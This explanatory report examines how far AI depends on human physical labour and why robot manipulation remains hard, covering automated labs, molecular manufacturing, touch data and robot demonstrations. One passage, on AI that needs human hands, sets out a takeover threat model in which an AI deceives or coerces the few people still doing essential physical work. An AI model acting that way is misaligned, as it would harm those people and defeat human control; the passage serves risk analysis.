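In chemical plants, software already reads the sensors and adjusts valves and pumps many times a minute. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported that an AI had controlled a distillation column at a working chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had been setting the valves themselves because conventional control software could not control the column. The AI had learned by trial and error in simulation and was far more specialised than today's general models. The valves were already connected to the control system, so the plant didn't need a robot to turn them.

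An AI can also use computer-controlled machine tools. It can write the program a milling machine follows to cut a new pump shaft, but in many workshops a person still clamps the steel in place and replaces worn cutters. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects such arrangements to last. Debating the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he said that for most tasks a simple, cheap robot can already do about 90% of the job if a person puts the box of parts next to it. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and hire someone for the rest.

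In biology, AI has gone further with connected machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed each round of experiments, and the machines mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured how brightly the product glowed. GPT-5 then interpreted the measurements and planned the next round. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day.

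The OpenAI and Ginkgo paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the protein cost 40% less per gram than with the best earlier method, and that each litre yielded 27% more of it. SynBioBeta gives the cost as $422 a gram, down from $698. Those costs cover the ingredients of the reaction, not the laboratory. The results are also for a single protein, a common benchmark that glows green, so a machine can measure the yield with a light sensor. Another protein might need a slower and more awkward test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

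OpenAI argues that much of life science is limited by how many rounds of experiments people can get through, and that automated laboratories remove this limit. The argument is good for this kind of experiment, since few people would want to plan 200 mixtures a day for six months. But the machines were moving small amounts of liquid between standard containers, a task that engineers had already made uniform before GPT-5 was used, unlike work on a rusted flange. An AI could design more laboratories and factories on the same principle, but somebody would have to build and equip them.

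### Who did the bench work?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system includes repeated DNA like that in CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed short stretches of DNA repeating beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search.

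Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same thing. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN that he couldn't show Anthropic had taken the work (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Scripps News). He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the announcement implied. Anthropic noted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, The Indian Express), but it claims Claude was the first to recognise the wider system around it.

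The two sides disagree about who did the thinking, but nobody disputes Anthropic's statement that human scientists carried out all the experiments. The scientists still don't know what the system does. The search took twenty-one hours, but the remaining laboratory work could take much longer, and if Mestre is right, AI contributed less even to the search. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology will eventually need robots for the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, but that from what he has seen of robotics, "we aren't really close". Ginkgo's machines did well because they repeated the same few operations thousands of times, whereas working out what an unfamiliar enzyme does may require a different experiment every week. Anthropic says it is investing in ways for its models to operate physical devices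 safely.

An AI can also buy physical work without directing anyone's hands. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design proteins that stick to chosen targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* says two outside laboratories did the testing. Machine shops, hauliers and repair contractors sell their services in much the same way. An AI that can send a drawing and pay an invoice can therefore get a lot done, at the price and speed of the people it hires.

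### What holds intelligence back?

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave five reasons why extra intelligence might achieve less than people hoped if everything else stayed the same. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't begin until the last one has finished. Sometimes the data doesn't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little evidence to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that a brilliant AI could predict them only slightly better than people can now. Laws and human habits prevent or slow some things, and the laws of physics make others impossible.

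Amodei thought these limits would restrict AI heavily at first but less over time, because intelligence can find ways round many of them. An AI might invent a cell test that replaces a slow animal test, design an instrument that gathers missing data, or help reform clinical trials. He guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expected AI to direct lab work as well, contrary to the view that it can only analyse data. It would tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students, or control the laboratory's robots directly.

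The professor comparison is reasonable for biology. The world already has many laboratories and many people who know how to work in them, and one well-chosen experiment can replace dozens of poor ones. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in a high estimate, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Choosing the right work saves labour in a chemical plant too. An AI that correctly predicted the worn bearing would last until the next planned shutdown could save the fitter an emergency repair.

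His reply is weaker when getting around a limit requires a construction project. A larger particle accelerator would supply the missing data, but people would first have to dig the tunnel and install the magnets, so the shortage of data becomes a shortage of workers. His list also has no separate entry for handling objects. He assumed an AI that could operate existing tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, or have people do the rest. That is reasonable for his question about what AI could do for science and medicine, but it leaves out how much manual work the rest of the economy would need and how many people would be available to do it.

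### Could molecular machines make robots unnecessary?

AI may be able to avoid large robots altogether. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Nanosystems* (1992) that machines built from individual molecules could make other objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. If an AI could design such machines and they could copy themselves, it would not need a robot that could find a bolt by touch, and it might be able to build things without bolts.

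Living things are the best evidence that tiny machines could reproduce themselves. Some bacteria copy themselves in hours, from simple ingredients and without hands. Davidson and Hadshar say small things can grow faster than large ones partly because they have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material more quickly. They expect nanotechnology to come last, after robot factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, gives the same order but calls the technology atomically precise manufacturing. Cotra thinks it might come first. In her debate with Lee, she imagined very intelligent AI systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that could reproduce.

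The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that a machine assembling molecules would need fingers made of atoms. The fingers would be too thick to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and they would stick to the atoms they were meant to release. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without any fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and that biology can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's answer shows that chemistry allows some kind of precise assembly, but not that anyone could extend this assembly to the range of materials modern industry uses. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such manufacturing systems would work.

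Even if Drexler was right about the chemistry, the first of these machines would have to be built in an ordinary laboratory. Cotra's route begins with AI-directed experiments, so it would face slow cells and failed measurements before it could get around the shortage of robots. But it would need far fewer workers than running the world's farms and factories, so a lack of workers wouldn't rule it out. Its feasibility depends on how many experiments the AI would need, which nobody knows. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find something eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently call this route very unlikely.

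### An AI that needs human hands

All these routes depend on people for a while. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when that would stop being true. She defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died tomorrow, using whatever chips, power stations, factories and robots it had. It would have to repair the power supply just to stay on. To grow, it would eventually have to do things like mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says that AI clearly can't do this today but more likely than not will be able to within ten years.

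Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. He thinks AI could direct people much sooner. If people were willing, he says, an AI could run a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled workers might then be enough to keep the AI going. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, largely because the work is so spread out. For example, a mine in Chile needs somebody on site even if machines do 99% of the digging.

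The AI would also depend on what people know. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of what those workers knew was the right settings for one machine or what to do when a particular fault appears. Anyone directing an untrained worker at that machine would need the same knowledge. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such details because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. Both are possible, but trial and error in a working chip factory would be slow and expensive.

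AI's dependence on people also affects how dangerous it could be. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues that an AI would undermine its own survival if it harmed the people who maintain it, and that the most dangerous physical actions currently need several people to agree. Cotra accepts the first point for an AI that wants to wipe everyone out, but warns that an AI could take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs, perhaps because it had deceived or threatened them. So she wants someone to track how many people AI needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few hundred, an AI would have to win over or coerce only that many people.

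Ordinary employers would depend on their workers too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that constant direction could cost people some of their freedom, and they think pay for manual work might rise unless too many former office workers move into it. A fitter who dislikes being filmed all day can refuse to wear the camera, and the plant would have to negotiate with him until a robot can do tasks like starting a nut behind a flange.

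## Why is it hard for robots to handle objects?

After more than sixty years of attempts, robots are still bad at jobs like starting a nut by touch. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, doubts that the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars investors are spending on training humanoids will change this. He recounts that by 1961 Heinrich Ernst had written a doctoral thesis at MIT about a computer-controlled arm and hand that picked up and stacked blocks. Computers could already play decent checkers at the time.

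### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that getting a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test was comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He thought evolution explained the difference. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes him as writing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, reasoning seems difficult only because people are still new to it.

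Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that the genome is far too small to store that experience. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, or about 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the whole genome would fit on a cheap memory stick. People therefore inherit well-tuned equipment for learning the skills, including the senses, the layout of the brain and its way of learning, rather than the skills themselves. Erdil adds that for evolution to have tuned a skill this well, the skill must be old and must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

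Erdil's version also explains why these skills look easy. Almost everyone is good at picking up a cup, so nobody admires it, whereas the best mathematicians are far better at mathematics than most people. He calls this account speculative. In December 2024 he used it to predict that AI would automate much of software engineering and mathematics before car repair, plumbing or surgery, and that order has held so far.

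*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim. A fair test would sample from all possible tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for computers. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers have little reason to discuss either kind, so the paradox could simply reflect their focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for computers until neural networks transformed it in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind those networks had existed since the 1980s, and a similar breakthrough could come in robotics with little warning.

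The objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law that ranks every task. It is less convincing as an explanation of the trouble with robot hands, because engineers have paid attention to them since Ernst's thesis. They have lacked data, whereas the vision researchers of 2012 had huge collections of labelled photographs. The paradox also gave Moravec little help with his own forecasts. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 still hadn't appeared, partly because nobody wanted to buy the simple machines that were supposed to lead to them. Estimating how long the problem will last requires looking at what makes it hard.

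### From seeing an object to holding it

Suppose a robot has to lift the pump's new bearing off a bench and carry it to the shaft. The bearing is steel, weighs half a kilogram and has a film of oil on it.

The robot has to see where the bearing is and which way it faces. A camera records only the near side, so the software has to infer the rest of the shape. An image doesn't show weight or slipperiness directly, although an object's appearance offers clues. People estimate what an object is made of, use this to predict how much force they will need, and adapt quickly if they guess wrong, according to work that Brooks cites by Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden.

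The robot then chooses a grasp. Its fingers need to press on opposite sides of the bearing, in line with each other, or the bearing will twist out of its grip. The arm has to reach the bearing without hitting anything, and the hand can't cover any surface needed for the next step. For example, a robot that picks the bearing up by its central hole can't slide it onto the shaft.

When the fingers reach the bearing, the hand blocks much of the camera's view. People switch from sight to touch at about this point, according to The Robot Report. If one finger lands slightly before the other, it pushes the bearing along the bench or tips it over, and the position the robot worked out from the image is now wrong.

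Lifting the bearing depends on friction. With a gripper that has two flat fingers, the bearing stays put if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $N$ is the force with which each finger presses, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and steel, $m$ is the bearing's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The bearing's weight, $mg$, is 4.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the oil reduces $\mu$ to 0.1, each finger has to press five times as hard, with 24.5 newtons, and the camera may not show any difference. The robot could always squeeze hard, which would be fine for a steel bearing but would ruin a soft gasket.

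It helps a great deal to feel when an object starts to slip. Human fingertips contain coiled nerve endings called Meissner corpuscles, which detect the faint vibration of an object sliding against the skin, and people tighten their grip before they drop it. Fitting a bearing onto a shaft is harder still because the shaft pushes back. The robot has to tell a bearing that needs a firmer push from one that has jammed at an angle, because pushing harder is the wrong response to a jam.

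The outcome of contact is hard to predict because tiny differences can change it completely. A bolt that meets its nut at a slight tilt, for example, catches the wrong thread, and each further turn does more damage. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, explains that the result depends on slight changes in the shape of the materials and on friction, which varies with microscopic features of the surface. These are extremely difficult to measure. He writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

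Soft objects add another difficulty because they can change shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a steel bearing, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, so describing its shape would take many more, and the shape changes whenever the robot touches it. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, compares a wooden block, which can rest on one of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways. If the object is also behind a flange, the robot has to handle it without seeing it.

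People can't predict these details either. They start with a rough guess and correct it as they go, so a robot might manage without a precise model of friction if it could feel what was happening and respond in time.

### How quickly does a controller have to respond?

Suppose the grip on the bearing fails completely. If $t$ is the time since it failed, the bearing has fallen a distance

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

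With $g$ at 9.8 metres per second squared, the bearing falls about 0.5 millimetres in the first 10 milliseconds. Because the distance grows with the square of the time, it has fallen about 5 centimetres after 100 milliseconds and is probably out of the robot's fingers. If it started a metre above the floor, it lands in less than half a second, long before a controller that needs two seconds to select an action could respond.

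Real controllers can be barely fast enough to catch a slipping object. *IronMind* (2026) ran a learned controller on a humanoid robot at ten cycles a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. Most slips start gradually, which makes this delay less serious. If friction still carries 90% of the bearing's weight, the bearing slides only about 5 millimetres in that time. People themselves take about 70 milliseconds to tighten their grip after a slip, and they cope partly by squeezing a little harder than necessary from the start.

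This is also why robot companies pair large, slow models with faster low-level control. If the fingers have a sensor that detects slips, a simple loop that runs hundreds of times a second can tighten them as soon as a slip starts. Binder adds that a model could eventually run many times faster than a person thinks, in which case speed would stop being a problem. A slow reasoning model can't react in time to move the fingers directly, but its slowness doesn't prevent it from planning the repair.

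### The missing record of touch

The fast loop still has to respond correctly, and machines now learn most such skills from large amounts of data. Brooks argues that nobody has the right data for touch, because nobody has developed ways to record it and send it to someone far away. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, because people had already developed ways to do this. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs.

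Brooks also thinks the successful systems depended on careful preparation of the raw signal, often modelled on human senses. This part of his argument is weaker, because later image models did well with less built-in structure once they had enough pictures. That suggests the preparation mainly reduces the amount of data a system needs. Robotics engineers are short of data, however, so they may still need it.

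Robots have much less training data than vision-language models. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot in the same way would require video together with the commands that moved the robot's motors, and the largest such collection he knew of in August 2025 amounted to about one year of data. Companies had gathered it in less than a year, so at that rate they would need another 100,000 years to catch up.

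The 100,000-year figure is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, and Goldberg doesn't expect people to wait that long. Collection has already sped up. Generalist AI, a robotics company, has reported training on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field. That is about 31 years of data, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 3,000. Even the full 100,000 years may be affordable. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, operators would cost about $18 billion for the 876 million hours, not counting the robots. Venture funding for humanoid robots has reached the same order of magnitude in a single year, according to Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026).

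Nobody knows whether robots need that much. A child learns to handle objects in a few years, so not every learner needs 100,000 years. But children may have the inherited advantages that Erdil describes.

Epoch AI found indirect evidence of the shortage in how much computing power developers use. As of August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. Epoch got this figure by fitting a trend to 14 leading manipulation models and comparing it with the trend for frontier models. It counted the compute used to train every part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. The robot-specific training used much less compute. Epoch left out some important systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute well enough.

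Many of the companies behind the best manipulation models also build far larger models for other purposes, so they could presumably afford to spend more on robots. Epoch infers that they don't yet know how to use more compute effectively, particularly because data is scarce. It bases this on conversations with roboticists and their public comments, not on measurements. If Epoch is right, progress could be fast once the data exists, because the companies already have the chips and money.

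### Five ways to get more data

The most direct way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records video and the movement of every joint. In Shanghai, the robot maker AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where remote-controlled robots practise in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store, according to Hindustan Times. The data fits the robot exactly because it came from one. But it is slow to collect, since eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data, and it has the same flaws as the operator's performance. According to Holson, operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrist or anything at its fingertips, and they have trouble doing more with the fingers than opening and closing them. He guessed in 2025 that the resulting skills were accurate to within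 one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels but far too imprecise for starting a nut on a bolt.

Companies can record people instead of robots. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors at work and also runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear them. A customer's first three-hour clean is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because a second recording of the same kitchen is worth less. Human workers are fast and skilled, and they go to places where no robot can work yet. But their bodies differ from a robot's, and video from a head camera does not record how much force they apply.

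Researchers have begun to measure how much these recordings help. In *EgoScale* (2026), prediction errors fell steadily as the amount of first-person human video grew, and lower errors correlated with better performance on a real robot. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) describes a test in which researchers kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased only the human video. The video contains no motor commands, so they compared three ways of labelling the movements. Each figure is the average success rate over three tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

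| How the video was labelled | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked hand movements | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Actions inferred by DreamDojo's model | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Actions inferred by LAPT-Scale's model | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

Each figure comes from only 60 attempts, so small differences mean little. But 5,000 hours of video helped a lot with the best labels and apparently not at all with tracked hand movements. A company that collects a lot of video may therefore gain much less than it expects if it can't work out what the hands in the video were doing.

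Simulation avoids the slow collection of data from real robots, because a computer can run through years of practice in a short time. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but much less well for handling objects, because the simulator has to model contact and friction accurately and small errors can ruin the result. A robot may therefore succeed in the simulator but fail on a real bench, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. OpenAI partly overcame this gap in 2019, when it trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a real Rubik's Cube. It varied friction and other conditions so widely that reality resembled one more variation, but the hand still failed most of the time on the hardest scrambles.

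Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a related weakness as the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised only in simulation is like a gymnast doing a familiar routine blindfolded. It performs impressively until something unexpected, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in its way. Programmers can reduce this problem by adding random obstacles to the simulator, but that doesn't help with the bearing, because the simulator's friction can still be wrong.

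Some companies now train neural networks, called world models, to generate the practice environment. A world model learns from recordings and works like an interactive video, so nobody has to program each surface by hand. Developers of self-driving cars already use world models to simulate unusual situations, and Nvidia used its Cosmos world models to make training data for a robot. However, world models perform poorly in situations that their training data doesn't cover. To simulate a rusted nut reliably, developers may first have to record many rusted nuts, preferably with force measurements.

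Goldberg's favoured solution is to put robots to work and save the data. He calls this a "data flywheel", in which working robots produce data that improves them and lets them take on more work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. The machines relied on conventional engineering as well as learning, which made them reliable enough to earn money before the data existed. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Ambi later used the data to teach its machines to stack packages, a very different skill. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but Ambi is good evidence that it works for a narrow job.

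But a flywheel for general manual work needs general-purpose robots that someone is willing to use. If 10,000 of them worked around the clock, they would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in ten years. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work, or extra computation during one attempt. They don't show how quickly a robot would improve on the job, and the flywheel depends on that.

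### Does more data solve the problem?

More data generally helps. *Physical AI* cites Sartor and Thompson's 2025 analysis of 327 papers, which found that robots improve with data, model size and compute about as regularly as language models do, and faster. Variety in the data matters too. In a study by Lin and colleagues that the review describes, robots coped better with new places and objects when they had trained in more places and with more objects, but extra demonstrations in places already in the training data soon stopped helping. Asimov's discount for the first clean fits this finding.

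*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) provides one of the clearest measurements of how the amount of training data affects success on real tasks. Researchers trained versions of a manipulation model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data and tested them in unfamiliar conditions without further practice. The success rate rose with each increase in data, from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The researchers didn't hold compute equal between the versions, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

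Between 300 and 30,000 hours, each tenfold increase in data added about 13.5 percentage points to the success rate. If that trend continued, reaching 99% would take some 40,000 years of data, which a fleet of 10,000 robots could collect in four years. If the faster improvement between 5,000 and 30,000 hours continued instead, it would take about 1,200 years of data, which the same fleet could collect in about six weeks. These figures are not forecasts, because success rates don't rise in a straight line up to 100% and a better method could change the slope. But the same four measurements are compatible with both a short delay and a fairly long one.

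Precision may be a separate problem. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that a robot can be excellent at coping with new situations while its manipulation data still limits how precisely it moves. Precision can also improve slowly with more data. In *IronMind*, increasing the training data fortyfold, from 250 to 10,000 hours, reduced the error in how far the hand should open by only a fifth, from about 20 millimetres to 16. Starting a nut on a thread requires an accuracy of well under a millimetre. The researchers measured the error without running a robot, and later training on the robot itself should reduce it.

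### How much does the hand matter?

This data would be of limited use if the robot's hands couldn't do the work. Most robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use.

Brooks's main argument is about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Different receptors respond to different things, such as steady pressure, stretching and slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick one up from the table and needs four times as long. When Brooks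 published his essay, Tesla and the robotics company Figure were planning to train their humanoids mainly on video of people at work, which contains no information about touch or force. He thinks it will be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human ones but doesn't think this matters much for physical production. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable. People with numb fingertips grip harder and fumble quick movements, but they can lift a glass full to the brim. Ian Waterman, who lost his sense of touch below the neck, learned to guide his movements by sight. Binder adds that machines don't need hands to hold tools, because engineers can bolt a welding torch or a screwdriver onto a robot's arm.

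Some of these tools can replace the sense of touch. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from changes in resistance as the screw turns, which is roughly what the fitter feels for with the nut. But a person usually still has to feed in and position the parts.

The two men draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence about numb fingers. Brooks stresses that the match task took four times as long, while Binder stresses that people with numb fingers still get things done. For much factory work, Binder's emphasis seems right. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked day and night would do six hours' worth of human work a day, which could be worthwhile if the robot was cheap. Slowness matters more when a whole plant is stopped, waiting for its pump.

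Brooks could reply that the people in Binder's examples can feel more than Binder suggests. The woman with the match had lost feeling only in her fingertips, and someone with a hook can feel the pull of the cable and the pressure on the rest of the arm. They also had human brains with years of practice. Binder would say that their brains and practice support his argument, because he is asking what robots could do if an AI as capable as those people controlled them. But Waterman's method wouldn't work behind a flange, where he couldn't have seen his hand.

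Some of Brooks's evidence is already out of date. He cited fifteen challenges that Holson had set for humanoids, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, and said any eight-year-old could do them. According to Binder, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months of Holson's list, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder challenges, which robots have not yet met. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks expected, at least where the robot can see what it is doing.

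Touch sensors are improving too. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand from the Singaporean company Sharpa. Sharpa claims that each fingertip has more than 1,000 sensors, about as many as a person's, and that the hand can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, roughly the weight of half a gram. On a fitter's robot, the sensors would have to survive oil, grit and constant rubbing. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but still can't match the sensitivity of human ones. Someone would also have to train the controller to interpret the signals, which again requires recordings of touch.

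Much of the disagreement between Brooks and Binder comes from their different goals. Brooks is criticising companies that promise a humanoid can take over a person's job without any change to the workplace. Binder is asking whether industry could produce goods without human labour, and he is willing to redesign the workplace. Both could be right if the factory is new and designed for robots. They do conflict over the existing chemical plant, where a robot would have to work around pipes and flanges designed for human hands.

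### What can a person do through the robot?

Teleoperation can show that a robot's body is good enough for a job even if its software isn't, as the NEO trial illustrated. Binder applies the same test to the recordings that companies collect for training, which show people using robots for a wide range of household and tabletop tasks, mostly with grippers much simpler than a human hand. A body that can fold one shirt can presumably fold others, though it may need better software to do so. Binder concludes that the bodies can already do much of the light, dexterous work that people do in factories.

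That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks on record, but few of them involve tools or heavy force. None of the humanoids in the videos Binder discusses uses a power tool or digs a hole. He suspects this is because their makers are designing them for homes, where safety matters more than strength. He notes that industrial arms can carry up to 2,300 kilograms, but those arms are large and usually fixed in place. To loosen a rusted bolt between the pipes, the plant needs a robot that is strong but small enough to reach it.

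A successful demonstration also doesn't show how long a robot's body will last. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent once every five seconds, day and night, would reach that number in a little over three years. A robot that passes the teleoperation test could still be too expensive to run if its fingers wear out within days, which is a particular risk in dusty or greasy workplaces.

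Speed is harder to judge, because a robot may be slow due to the difficulty of operating it remotely. An operator in a headset has a poor sense of depth, feels almost nothing and has to wait for the robot to respond. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by having a person hold a gripper that isn't attached to a robot, as Lin and colleagues did to collect their demonstrations. The person can then move at a natural pace and feel some of the force through the handle, so a task that is still slow or impossible probably needs a better gripper. This method doesn't test the robot's arm, which would have to be tested separately.

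The test is least informative for work that people do by feel, because a failure may be due to the robot's clumsy fingers or to the operator's inability to feel what they are touching. A group at MIT has built a device that might help to separate these causes. A robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the user's own hand and copies its movements. The user feels resistance at the joints, and sensors record what the robot's fingers touch. However, the user still feels much less through the joints than a person feels with a fingertip.

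Routing cables combines most of these problems. Workers still assemble the bundles of wires for cars and other machines mostly by hand. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but none can lay out a bundle from end to end, and laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clamps. Binder expects video models to help, since they are getting better at predicting how cables move. Cheap labour has also given companies little reason to solve the problem, so the lack of such a machine doesn't prove that one would be hard to build.

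## How well do robots do physical work today?

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, where Elon Musk told the audience that "Optimus is not a canned video". The robots were really there, but people were apparently controlling them remotely, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Guests couldn't tell whether Tesla had software that could do the same work without human control.

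### What a demonstration can show

Companies also choose which attempts to publish. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in ten and its makers film 20 attempts, the chance that they record at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

A long sequence without cuts is better evidence. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports the company Figure's claim that its humanoid performed 61 actions in a row, over four minutes, with nobody controlling it. If each action worked 90% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from mistakes, it would complete all 61 about once in 600 attempts. Figure's robot is presumably more reliable than that, at least in the room where Figure filmed it.

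The room where a robot is demonstrated matters because the company can practice there beforehand. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe a video in which a robot turns a key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. They infer that it had trained on that particular lock. In another demonstration, a robot at Berkeley helped assemble a shelf, but it could handle only one type of plank, the last plank had special handles, and a person drove all the screws.

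Athletic feats are even less informative about manual work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. Most of the sprinters then ran into the padded wall at the end, and one caught fire, according to Scientific American. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. A person who could sprint that fast could certainly hammer a nail, but Rodney Brooks warns that people wrongly assume the same of machines.

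### The Humanoid Olympics

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, Benjie Holson set fifteen chores as a contest for robots and filmed himself doing each one. The last column of the table shows which medals the company Physical Intelligence later won.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Physical Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Push door that closes itself | Pull door that closes itself | Gold |
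| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Bronze, silver |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key | All three |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand | Silver |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

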